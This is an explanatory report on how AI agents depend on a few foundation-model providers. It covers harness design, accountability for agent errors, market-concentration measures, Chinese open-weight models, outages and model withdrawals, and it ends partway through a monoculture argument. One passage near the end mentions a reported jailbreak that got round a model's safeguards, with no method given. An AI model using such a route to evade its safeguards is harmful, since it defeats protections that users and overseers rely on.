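# AI agents built on a few foundation models: how dependence spreads and who is accountable

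## What an AI agent is made of and who supplies each part

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, acting on other software along the way. It may search a database, edit files, fill in a web form or make a payment. Most agents on sale combine the work of several companies. One trains the model, another builds a product around it, and others run the databases, websites and payment systems the product uses. The customer then decides what the agent may do. People disagree about who is accountable when an agent causes harm, and the answer depends partly on which company supplied which part.

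### One request, step by step

A hotel guest writes in the hotel's chat window that a booking for the night of 14 March should be for the 15th. The hotel is the *deployer*, the business or person that sets an agent to work, grants its permissions and connects it to real systems. Weeks earlier, someone on the staff wrote instructions for the agent (confirm who the guest is, change dates freely, leave refunds above $100 to the front desk) and gave it a login to the reservation system.

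The guest's message goes first to the *harness*, the software that makes a model an agent by choosing what goes into its input (the prompt), running its tool calls and keeping its memory. The company that combines a model and a harness into a product is the *agent builder*. Here it might be Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a list of standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of the permissions and surroundings, and, at the end, the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that sets how much weight it should carry. The Codex software on the user's machine supplies the instructions and tool definitions, while OpenAI's server supplies the system message and fixes the order of the first items.

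The harness sends the prompt to a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The company that trains the model and offers access to it is the *model provider*. OpenAI provides GPT, Anthropic provides Claude and Google provides Gemini. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call request, which is text naming an action and its details. The model can't access the reservation system itself, so its first reply to the guest's message would probably be a request to look up the booking.

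The harness carries out that request by sending the query to the reservation system, which yet another company may host. That company is the *tool provider*, the company whose service an agent acts through. When the record comes back, the harness adds it to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model's next reply is a request to move the reservation to the 15th. The harness checks this request against the hotel's permissions, runs it and adds the result to the prompt. On the next pass, the model produces an ordinary sentence telling the guest that the booking now starts on 15 March. The loop stops because this reply contains no tool call. A harness can also end a run at a time limit or after a set number of rounds.

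An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed its task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by saying the flight is booked. The outcome, however, is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the hotel example, the guest reads text from the model provider's system, but the room depends on a record in the tool provider's system.

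Memory has a similar split. Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, and one turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the prompt may outgrow the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. Codex then requests a condensed version from OpenAI's server and continues from that. In a long exchange, the model might receive only a shortened form of what the guest wrote at the start. OpenAI is *vertically integrated* for Codex because it both provides the model and builds the agent, while the hotel's agent would involve a separate company for each role.

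### The harness and its many names

Engineers have not settled on a word for the software around the model. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguish the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which is additional software that gives the model tools, memory and planning aids. Other writers use "scaffold" for whatever engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes the run. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, reject that split because in practice the running software keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. By May 2026, the inconsistent usage had led Hugging Face to publish a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting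 Right* (2026). Here, "harness" means the whole layer, as it does for Gertler and colleagues, including what some sources call a scaffold or wrapper.

Gertler and colleagues divide that layer into eight components. Orchestration splits a task into steps and passes them between models, tools and people. At the hotel, it puts the identity check before the change of date and refers a large refund to the front desk. Three more components hold the working memory, the connections to tools and the standing procedures. Another checks and logs the agent's work, and another handles retries and timeouts. The last two are sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach, and the permission model, which determines what it may do without asking. Gertler and colleagues keep these two separate because either can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent that can reach only the hotel's reservation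 system could still delete the wrong guest's booking. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they present the scheme as a hypothesis for other kinds of agent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A tool provider runs an MCP server that lists the actions it offers, and any harness that supports the protocol can make those actions available to its model.

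Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. If the reservation company added a "cancel all" function, the hotel's agent might gain a power that nobody at the hotel had considered.

For this reason, the unit that matters is often the *configuration*, a specific combination of model version, harness, tools, permissions and instructions. Anthropic makes the same point about testing, where "an agent" always means the harness and the model working together, and changing the harness alone can shift a model's score several-fold. At least four parties contribute to the hotel's configuration, and any of them can change it.

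### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Suppose the correction goes wrong because the search returns two guests with the same surname and the agent moves the wrong guest's reservation. That guest arrives on the 14th, finds the hotel full and pays for a room elsewhere. People will ask who was responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings.

More people share causal responsibility than any other kind. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) counts a person as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without something that person did or failed to do. By this test, the causes may include the first guest, who gave only a surname, the hotel employee who let the agent edit any reservation, the engineers who left out a check on the booking number, and the people who trained the model. A person can be one of these causes without being the main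 cause or deserving blame.

Moral responsibility also requires that the person acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion, and Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only in limited cases. An executive who could not have foreseen the particular error is still at fault if errors of that kind were likely and the executive should have known it. An engineer at the agent builder who saw the search return two guests during testing and shipped the product anyway bears some of the blame, while the guest who signed with a surname bears none.

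*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome to others and to face consequences for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its version from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must respond and may face sanctions. The hotel may owe the stranded guest an account of what happened, and the agent builder may owe one to the hotel. The accountable party need not be at fault, since institutions sometimes hold someone accountable who has the money, can explain what happened, or holds a senior enough post.

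*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The hotel might have to pay for the other room even if its staff did nothing wrong, and might do so without anyone finding out why the agent picked the wrong record. The information ethicist Helen Nissenbaum advised keeping accountability separate from liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Accountability involves examining what everyone involved did, and a legal system could do this poorly even if it compensates victims well.

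### The problem of many hands

The hotel case already has many causes, which makes it hard to hold any one person to account. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. He was writing about the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual answers at the time were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and could have avoided.

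Much of Thompson's work is about refuting excuses, including one that is useful to companies in a competitive market, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." An agent builder could say that the hotel would otherwise have bought a rival's product with the same flaw. But every rival could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for a flaw that all of them chose to ship. Thompson therefore adjusts the test for causes so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had no other sufficient act been available.

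He concedes that this has a limit. After an oil spill or a financial crash, investigators can find every individual who made a mistake and still find that the harm far exceeds their combined faults. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and change it when it looks dangerous, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. Somebody inside a ministry or a firm has the authority to appoint them. It is less clear who would do so for a hotel, a software company, a model provider and a database host that are linked only by contracts, or perhaps not even by those.

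Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she found it. Companies produce software without any one person deciding everything. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and borrow others from outside. Finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail, and its faults can be hard to tell from faults in the code. Nissenbaum observed that the most visible trigger of a mishap is often far from where someone made the decision that mattered. For example, a hotel guest sees a chat window, but the decision to search by surname was made at another company, perhaps a year before.

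The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts a well-known example. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame a single person, since any one failing might have been harmless without the others. That did not clear everyone of blame, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

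Foundation models add a further complication. In a 2022 paper that predates the current generation of agents, Cooper and colleagues observed that companies were building on large pre-trained models from other companies, so that one component of a system was itself the work of many people. A general-purpose model is then used for a narrow task its makers may never have considered. If the makers were vague about what the model was suitable for, they could be partly to blame for resulting harms. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

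### The AI Agent Index and its claim

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed public survey of these products. It covers 30 agents, with 45 fields of information on each, including the underlying model, the level of autonomy and the safety testing. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, handle varied tasks and make changes in other systems. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and prominent by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more. Twelve of the 30 are chat products, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for business tasks.

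Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no experiments on the agents, so an empty field in the Index means they found nothing, and a company may do more than it publishes. They left out domain-specific agents, so a product built solely for legal work is absent even if many law firms use it. They invited companies to correct the entries, and 23% responded in some form, but substantive comments covered only four of the 30 agents. The information stops at 31 December 2025. Each entry is a product, so one company can have several, and OpenAI has five. The Index's count of 20 out of 30 agents supporting MCP therefore describes prominent products at the end of 2025 and is not weighted by how many people use each one.

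The AI Agent Index infers that accountability is diffused, so that "no single entity bears clear responsibility", because the layers depend on one another and most of the agents rely on a few companies' models. This inference rests on the architecture, and none of the survey's 1,350 fields measures it. The paper cites Cooper and colleagues in support, who found accountability hard to locate but not lost. The Index's website makes the milder claim that spreading responsibility across several actors reduces "clarity over who is accountable".

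The stronger sentence is nearly obvious if responsibility means causation, since no one company made every part of the hotel's agent. It is a much bolder claim if responsibility means accountability or liability, because it then implies that the guest who paid for a second room has nobody in particular to turn to. The opposing view is that existing law already makes someone answerable to that guest, whichever part failed, and that the companies further up the supply chain can argue among themselves over who pays.

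## How many products rest on how few models

Many hotels could use the same agent product, and dozens of companies sell such products, but most of those companies get their models from the same three suppliers. Staufer and colleagues found that, among the developers of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. Most of the others relied mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

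Of the 30 agents, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten, companies incorporated in China make five, and agent builders such as Salesforce, Perplexity and Zapier make the other 15. If the Chinese companies all use their own models, at most 25 of the 30 products can depend on the three big model families. Staufer and colleagues give no exact count, writing "almost all" in one place and "the majority" in another. "Almost all" is fair for products made outside China but slightly overstates the share for the whole list.

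The claim that only these companies run their own models may also be too strong. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) counts Microsoft and IBM among 36 major model providers, and both have a product in the Index. But a company can train models and still use someone else's for its agents. According to records Cen and colleagues collected, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one.

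Staufer and colleagues see a risk in so many products sharing a few suppliers, since one outage or price rise could affect them all. They also note that it could reduce evaluators' work, because there are fewer models to study.

### What a choice of model is worth

Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different providers. These appear to be the nine business platforms, out of 13, that offer a choice of model. Six of the 12 chat products and one of the five browser agents also let users pick a model, but the choice may be limited to one model family. Claude Code, for example, runs any Claude model and no others. HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, supports only OpenAI's models and picks one automatically.

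A choice of provider helps a single customer. If the hotel's platform offered GPT, Claude and Gemini, the hotel could leave a provider that raised its prices, though switching would be harder the more it had built around the old model. DoorDash, the US food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. It could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has engineers to do this work, whereas a hotel would probably have to ask its agent builder.

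Being able to choose between models helps the market as a whole less than it helps an individual customer. If every platform offers the same three model families, the market still depends on three companies, however customers divide themselves among them. A customer who leaves one provider can only switch to one of the other two.

Buying from a different seller doesn't always help either, because model providers also sell through other companies. Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology in its own products, and ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. A hotel comparing offers from Microsoft and Google Cloud could be choosing between two sellers of the same model.

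### Measuring concentration

A count of suppliers leaves out how big each one is. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, takes size into account by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share of the market, written as a fraction, and n is the number of companies. Squaring gives large shares more weight. The HHI is 1 when one company has the whole market and 1/n when n companies have equal shares. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is therefore the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same score.

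Suppose three model providers supply every agent on the market, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The HHI is the sum of the squared shares, 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345. Its reciprocal is about 2.9, close to the maximum of 3 for three equal shares. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, customers would still have three providers to choose from, but most would use the same one. The HHI would then be 0.66 and the reciprocal about 1.5.

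Cen and colleagues applied this measure to the AI industry in November 2026. They searched Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments involving each of their 36 model providers, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from the pages, including its type and direction. The result draws on over 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. Of the 50 relationships they tried to check by hand, 45 were right on every point, one had an error, and they could not check the other four against their sources.

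For established ties between companies, they found the following:

| Kind of tie | Companies | Relationships held by the top tenth | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| AI data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |

Chips and computing come out as more concentrated than models, so the model providers have a narrow supply chain of their own.

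The figure of 27.6 for models differs greatly from the Index's three families, mainly because the two studies count different things. Staufer and colleagues looked at which model runs each product. Cen and colleagues counted documented relationships, so a partnership that produces one pilot project counts as much as a contract worth billions. They also counted a relationship again each month it appeared in the news. These counts don't measure sales or which model a customer's request reaches. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

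The shares are also spread over all 1,204 companies, including buyers, which can make a market look less concentrated than it is. For example, if one supplier has 100 customers and no competitors, and each tie counts once for the supplier and once for the customer, the supplier holds half of the total and each customer holds half a percent. The HHI is then about 0.25 and its reciprocal about 4, even though every customer depends on the same company.

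Cen and colleagues began with 36 providers, so they take a reciprocal below 36 as a sign of concentration. This comparison is weak because the number 36 came from their choice of search terms, and a longer list would probably have turned up more ties for more companies. Their rankings are more helpful. Among ties that involve models, they count how many organisations each company is connected to outside its own cluster of close partners. OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168, ahead of Meta in fourth place with 104. The same three companies lead by this measure, but by less than the Index would suggest.

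### Whether concentration is rising

Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising. They report that three measures trended roughly upward between December 2022 and June 2026: the top tenth's share of relationships, the reciprocal of the HHI, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (every company has the same share) to 1 (one company has everything). The increases in the top tenth's share and the Gini coefficient fit their conclusion. But a rising reciprocal means that concentration is falling, because the paper defines it as the equivalent number of equal-sized companies.

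The text's mention of the reciprocal may be a mistake for the HHI. But all three measures can also rise together if many small companies enter a market. Suppose a market has ten companies of equal size. The reciprocal is 10, and the top tenth, which is one company, holds 10% of the market. Some years later there are 200 companies, of which twenty hold 95% of the market in equal parts and the other 180 share the rest. The reciprocal has risen to about 22, and the top tenth now holds 95%. Inequality is much greater, but buyers can choose from twenty large suppliers instead of ten.

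The reciprocal is more relevant to concerns about dependence on a few suppliers, and by this account it has moved in a reassuring direction. However, the trend covers the whole network, including chips and investments, so it is poor evidence on whether agents rely on fewer models than before.

Sales or usage figures would measure that more directly, but neither study has them. Even sales figures would miss part of the market, because some companies now use models without paying the developers of those models.

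### Free models from China

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so others can run and alter it without its maker's involvement. Several of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In March 2026, millions of people in China connected Qwen and other Chinese models to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

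American companies are adopting these models too. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House of Representatives' homeland security and China committees published the results of a seven-month inquiry into the practice. The inquiry found start-ups and Fortune 500 companies choosing Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Another report, reposted on Slashdot in July, named the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy as public advocates of using Chinese models to cut costs.

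IANS gives details of the three companies the committees looked at closely. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to help summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families whose computing and operating costs came to at least $5,000 each. Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese model developer or has paid one, so a table of sales by model provider would show none of this use.

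The House report is partly advocacy. It argues for an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and it compares the models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from telephone networks. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the $5,000 threshold is low enough to include small experiments. The details are still fairly strong evidence because they came from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese technology to these committees.

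Most of this would not appear in the Index. Its researchers considered Cursor, a coding agent made by the third company, Anysphere, but left it out of the 30. Airbnb built its assistant for its own customers and doesn't sell it as a product. General-purpose agents sold outside China may rest almost entirely on three model families, while the agents that companies build for themselves may use a wider range.

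Downloading a model also changes how a company depends on its maker. A provider that rents out its model can withdraw it or change the price, but Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen even if Alibaba changed the terms for newer versions. The maker still has some power over access to those newer versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that couldn't get newer versions could keep using its existing copy but might gradually fall behind its competitors.

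The Chinese models may not be fully independent of the American ones. The committee chairs cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce some of their abilities. If so, a customer who switches from an American model to one of theirs gets a new supplier, but the new model learned partly from American models.

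### Products that do not name their model

Counting suppliers is even harder when a company gives someone else's model a new name. In March 2026, Anysphere released a model called Composer 2 for Cursor and said it performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. IANS, summarising the House report, says the connection became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

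The two accounts agree that users did not know at first. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could not have told from the product's name that it was built on one. The omission at launch doesn't prove that Anysphere meant to hide anything, and adapting an open-weight model is an ordinary use of it.

The House Homeland Security Committee is concerned that this can happen repeatedly. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without anyone having to disclose where it came from. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list that would help buyers identify the models inside a product and trace their origins. It is one of 12 recommendations in the report, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026).

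Hidden base models also distort measures of concentration. In the invented market with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, if the smallest company's model were an adapted version of the largest company's, the shares measured by underlying model would be 65% and 35%. The HHI would rise from 0.345 to 0.545, and the equivalent number of suppliers would fall from 2.9 to 1.8, even though no customer had changed products. Both the Index and the map by Cen and colleagues rely on public information, so neither can correct for undisclosed connections.

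### Model providers that own agent builders

Cursor now belongs to a company with its own AI models. Cen and colleagues record that SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The price was $60 billion, according to the report on Slashdot. SpaceX and Cursor have worked together on Grok since the purchase. Anysphere has told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Having an owner with its own model presumably makes that easier.

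The effect on concentration would depend partly on which models Grok replaced in Cursor. If Cursor replaced Kimi, the number of model families behind popular agents might stay the same. If it moved work from Claude or GPT to Grok, dependence on the three largest families would fall. In both cases, the market would lose a large agent builder that could choose among model providers without considering what its owner sells.

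One group's purchases don't establish a trend, but vertical integration was already common. The ten agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and the five from Chinese companies make up half of the Index, and Staufer and colleagues report that the makers of these agents run their own models. Many of the remaining agent builders therefore rent models from companies that compete with them. HubSpot, for instance, relies on OpenAI for Breeze, while OpenAI sells AgentKit, its own platform for building business agents.

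Investment creates looser ties between agent builders and model providers. Microsoft, which sells the agent platform Copilot Studio, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. The investment arm of Salesforce, which sells the agent platform Agentforce, joined funding rounds for Anthropic in 2023 and 2025. Each stake gives an agent builder a financial interest in one of the providers it might choose.

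Integration would help the hotel with the stranded guest, because a company that made both the model and the agent could not blame a separate model provider for moving the wrong reservation. The company could still blame the hotel's instructions or the reservation system.

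## How faults and decisions at a model company reach the products built on it

A hotel that rents its agent from an agent builder also depends on the model provider, even if the hotel and the provider have never dealt with each other. The provider's servers can fail, the model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, and the provider can withdraw the model or stop selling it to the agent builder. The model can also have a weakness that every product built on it inherits. All four problems occurred in 2025 and 2026.

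### Outages

Late on 9 June 2025, a scheduled update restarted the network management software on many of OpenAI's GPU servers, the machines that run its models. The restarted software clashed with another networking program, and the servers lost their connections. OpenAI reports that error rates peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and about 25% in its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. The worst hours were 2 to 8 a.m. in California, or 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Berlin. Engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly, and the API took about 13 hours to recover fully.

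An error rate like this disrupts an agent more than a chat, because an agent needs many successful calls in a row. Suppose a task takes 20 calls to the model and each fails independently 25% of the time. Without retries, the chance of finishing is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If the harness tries each call up to three times, the chance rises to about 73%. Retries help less in a real outage, since a call that has just failed will probably fail again a second later. A failure can also stop the agent halfway through a task. If it changes a booking by cancelling the old one before making a new one, the guest could end up with neither.

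Rival products can fail at the same time if they use the same provider. On 29 July 2026, errors rose across Anthropic's Claude models from 19:45 to 21:26 UTC, according to the status messages in IsDown's *Elevated errors across all models* (2026). Pingoru's *Elevated errors affecting Anthropic models* (2026) shows that Cursor reported trouble at 19:58 and closed the incident more than three hours later. GitHub posted its first notice about Copilot, a coding assistant that competes with Cursor, at 20:07. A programmer who switched from Claude in one product to Claude in the other could have met the same errors. Neither company could fix the fault, and Cursor's messages mostly repeated Anthropic's announcements.

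The outage had little effect on Copilot as a whole. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that failures peaked at 21% for Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest widely available model, but averaged 0.006% across all Copilot requests. Although a peak and an average aren't directly comparable, most Copilot requests evidently went to models that kept working.

Faults at two companies can also overlap. On 13 January 2026, GitHub made a configuration error while updating a model, and Copilot's error rate averaged 18%, peaking at 100%. GitHub reversed the change within the hour, but GitHub (2026) says full recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI's service was also degraded. Customers that morning had no obvious way to tell which company's fault was causing the errors they saw.

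### Why sharing a supplier makes failures coincide

Suppose there are 100 agent products and each is down 1% of the time. On average, one is down at any given moment, whether they have separate suppliers or all use the same model. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from its average, is very different:

- Separate suppliers that fail independently: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99
- One shared supplier: 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99

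If 100 products each have a separate supplier, the chance that ten or more are down at once is about one in 13 million. If they share one supplier, all 100 are down 1% of the time and none is down the rest of the time.

Real markets fall between these extremes. If each product uses one provider and the providers fail independently, the variance is 99 times the HHI, the measure of market concentration. The invented market with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% has an HHI of 0.345, so its variance is about 34. Cen and colleagues warn more generally that chokepoints in the supply chain can turn local shocks into system-wide ones.

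None of this shows in a single hotel's own figures, because its agent is down 1% of the time in every case. When that agent fails, a guest can try a travel site or another hotel, but their agents may be down too if they use the same model as the first hotel's.

### Changed behaviour under the same name

A fault can make a model's answers worse without stopping them, which is harder to notice than an outage. In August 2025, users began complaining about the quality of Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model.

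From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A separate configuration error on 25 August made the model occasionally pick tokens (the small pieces of text it generates one by one) that made no sense in context. Thai characters could appear in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. Another change that week exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable token.

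Even a low fault rate can affect many users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted and each was routed independently, someone who sent 50 messages would have about a one in three chance of encountering the fault. In practice the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This gave some users a much worse experience than the average.

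The agent builders had not changed their products' model name, harness or instructions, yet an apparently identical configuration could give different results from one day to the next. The effect also depended on where a company bought the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. On Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect these services.

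Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). An agent builder whose product got worse in late August would have had good reason to look for the cause in its own code first.

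Similar complaints about Claude Code arose in 2026. In April, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these problems also had specific technical causes, which it had documented and fixed.

The effect of a changed answer on a product depends on the product's other parts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how effects build up from one component to the next. In the paper's invented example, an employee remarks in passing to a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, which leads to a formal report. Components can also dampen an effect. For example, a harness that checks the booking number before every change would stop some bad answers that would lead to a lost reservation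 with another harness.

### Losing access to a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and GitHub added it to Copilot the same day. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and Copilot lost Fable 5 the same day.

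GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot that day and apologised for the disruption. Because of a rule about foreign nationals, American customers also lost access to the model, in products made by companies that the order did not address. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic was carrying out the government's decision, and it objected publicly. If a Copilot customer had complained, GitHub could have said that Anthropic had withdrawn the model, and Anthropic could have replied that the government had left it little choice. Both explanations would have been correct.

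A wider restriction could force some customers to stop using a provider altogether. In June, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to allow military use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The listing was due to take effect later in 2026 and could severely limit Anthropic's federal contracts.

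A commercial decision at a model company can disrupt the products built on its models. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, less than a week's notice that it would cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude models. Windsurf had some capacity through other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the models directly to free users and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Users with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect them to Windsurf.

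Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, but Anthropic, as a competitor as well as a supplier, had its own reason to stop selling. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

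Most withdrawals are more orderly. In May 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) told Copilot customers to move their workflows to other models because the provider was retiring that one. An intermediary can also retire its own service. GitHub closed GitHub Models, which had given developers access to a catalogue of models, on 30 July 2026, and scheduled short interruptions on 16 and 23 July as a warning. A planned interruption can reveal a forgotten dependency while there is still time to replace it.

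Providers can also change the terms of using a model. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whereas Copilot's other Claude models work without retention. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to accept the retention rule before anyone could use the model. The hotel's guests would have no such choice if an agent builder accepted the rule on the hotel's behalf.

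### Shared weaknesses and shared mistakes

The government issued its order because of a suspected weakness in the model. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore thought the order was disproportionate. It also said that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on a popular model may also work in many products built on it, unless their harnesses block it.

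Sharing a model can lead to worse results even when the model has no fault. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

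If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second must settle for the algorithm's second choice. With separate rankings, it often gets its own first choice. That fresh judgement can be worth more than a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a firm knows that its rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the staff, the firm does better with its own ranking. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better by using it too. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good, and the following holds:

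Total value with the shared algorithm = U(H) + U(AH) < U(H) + U(HH) = total value with separate staff rankings

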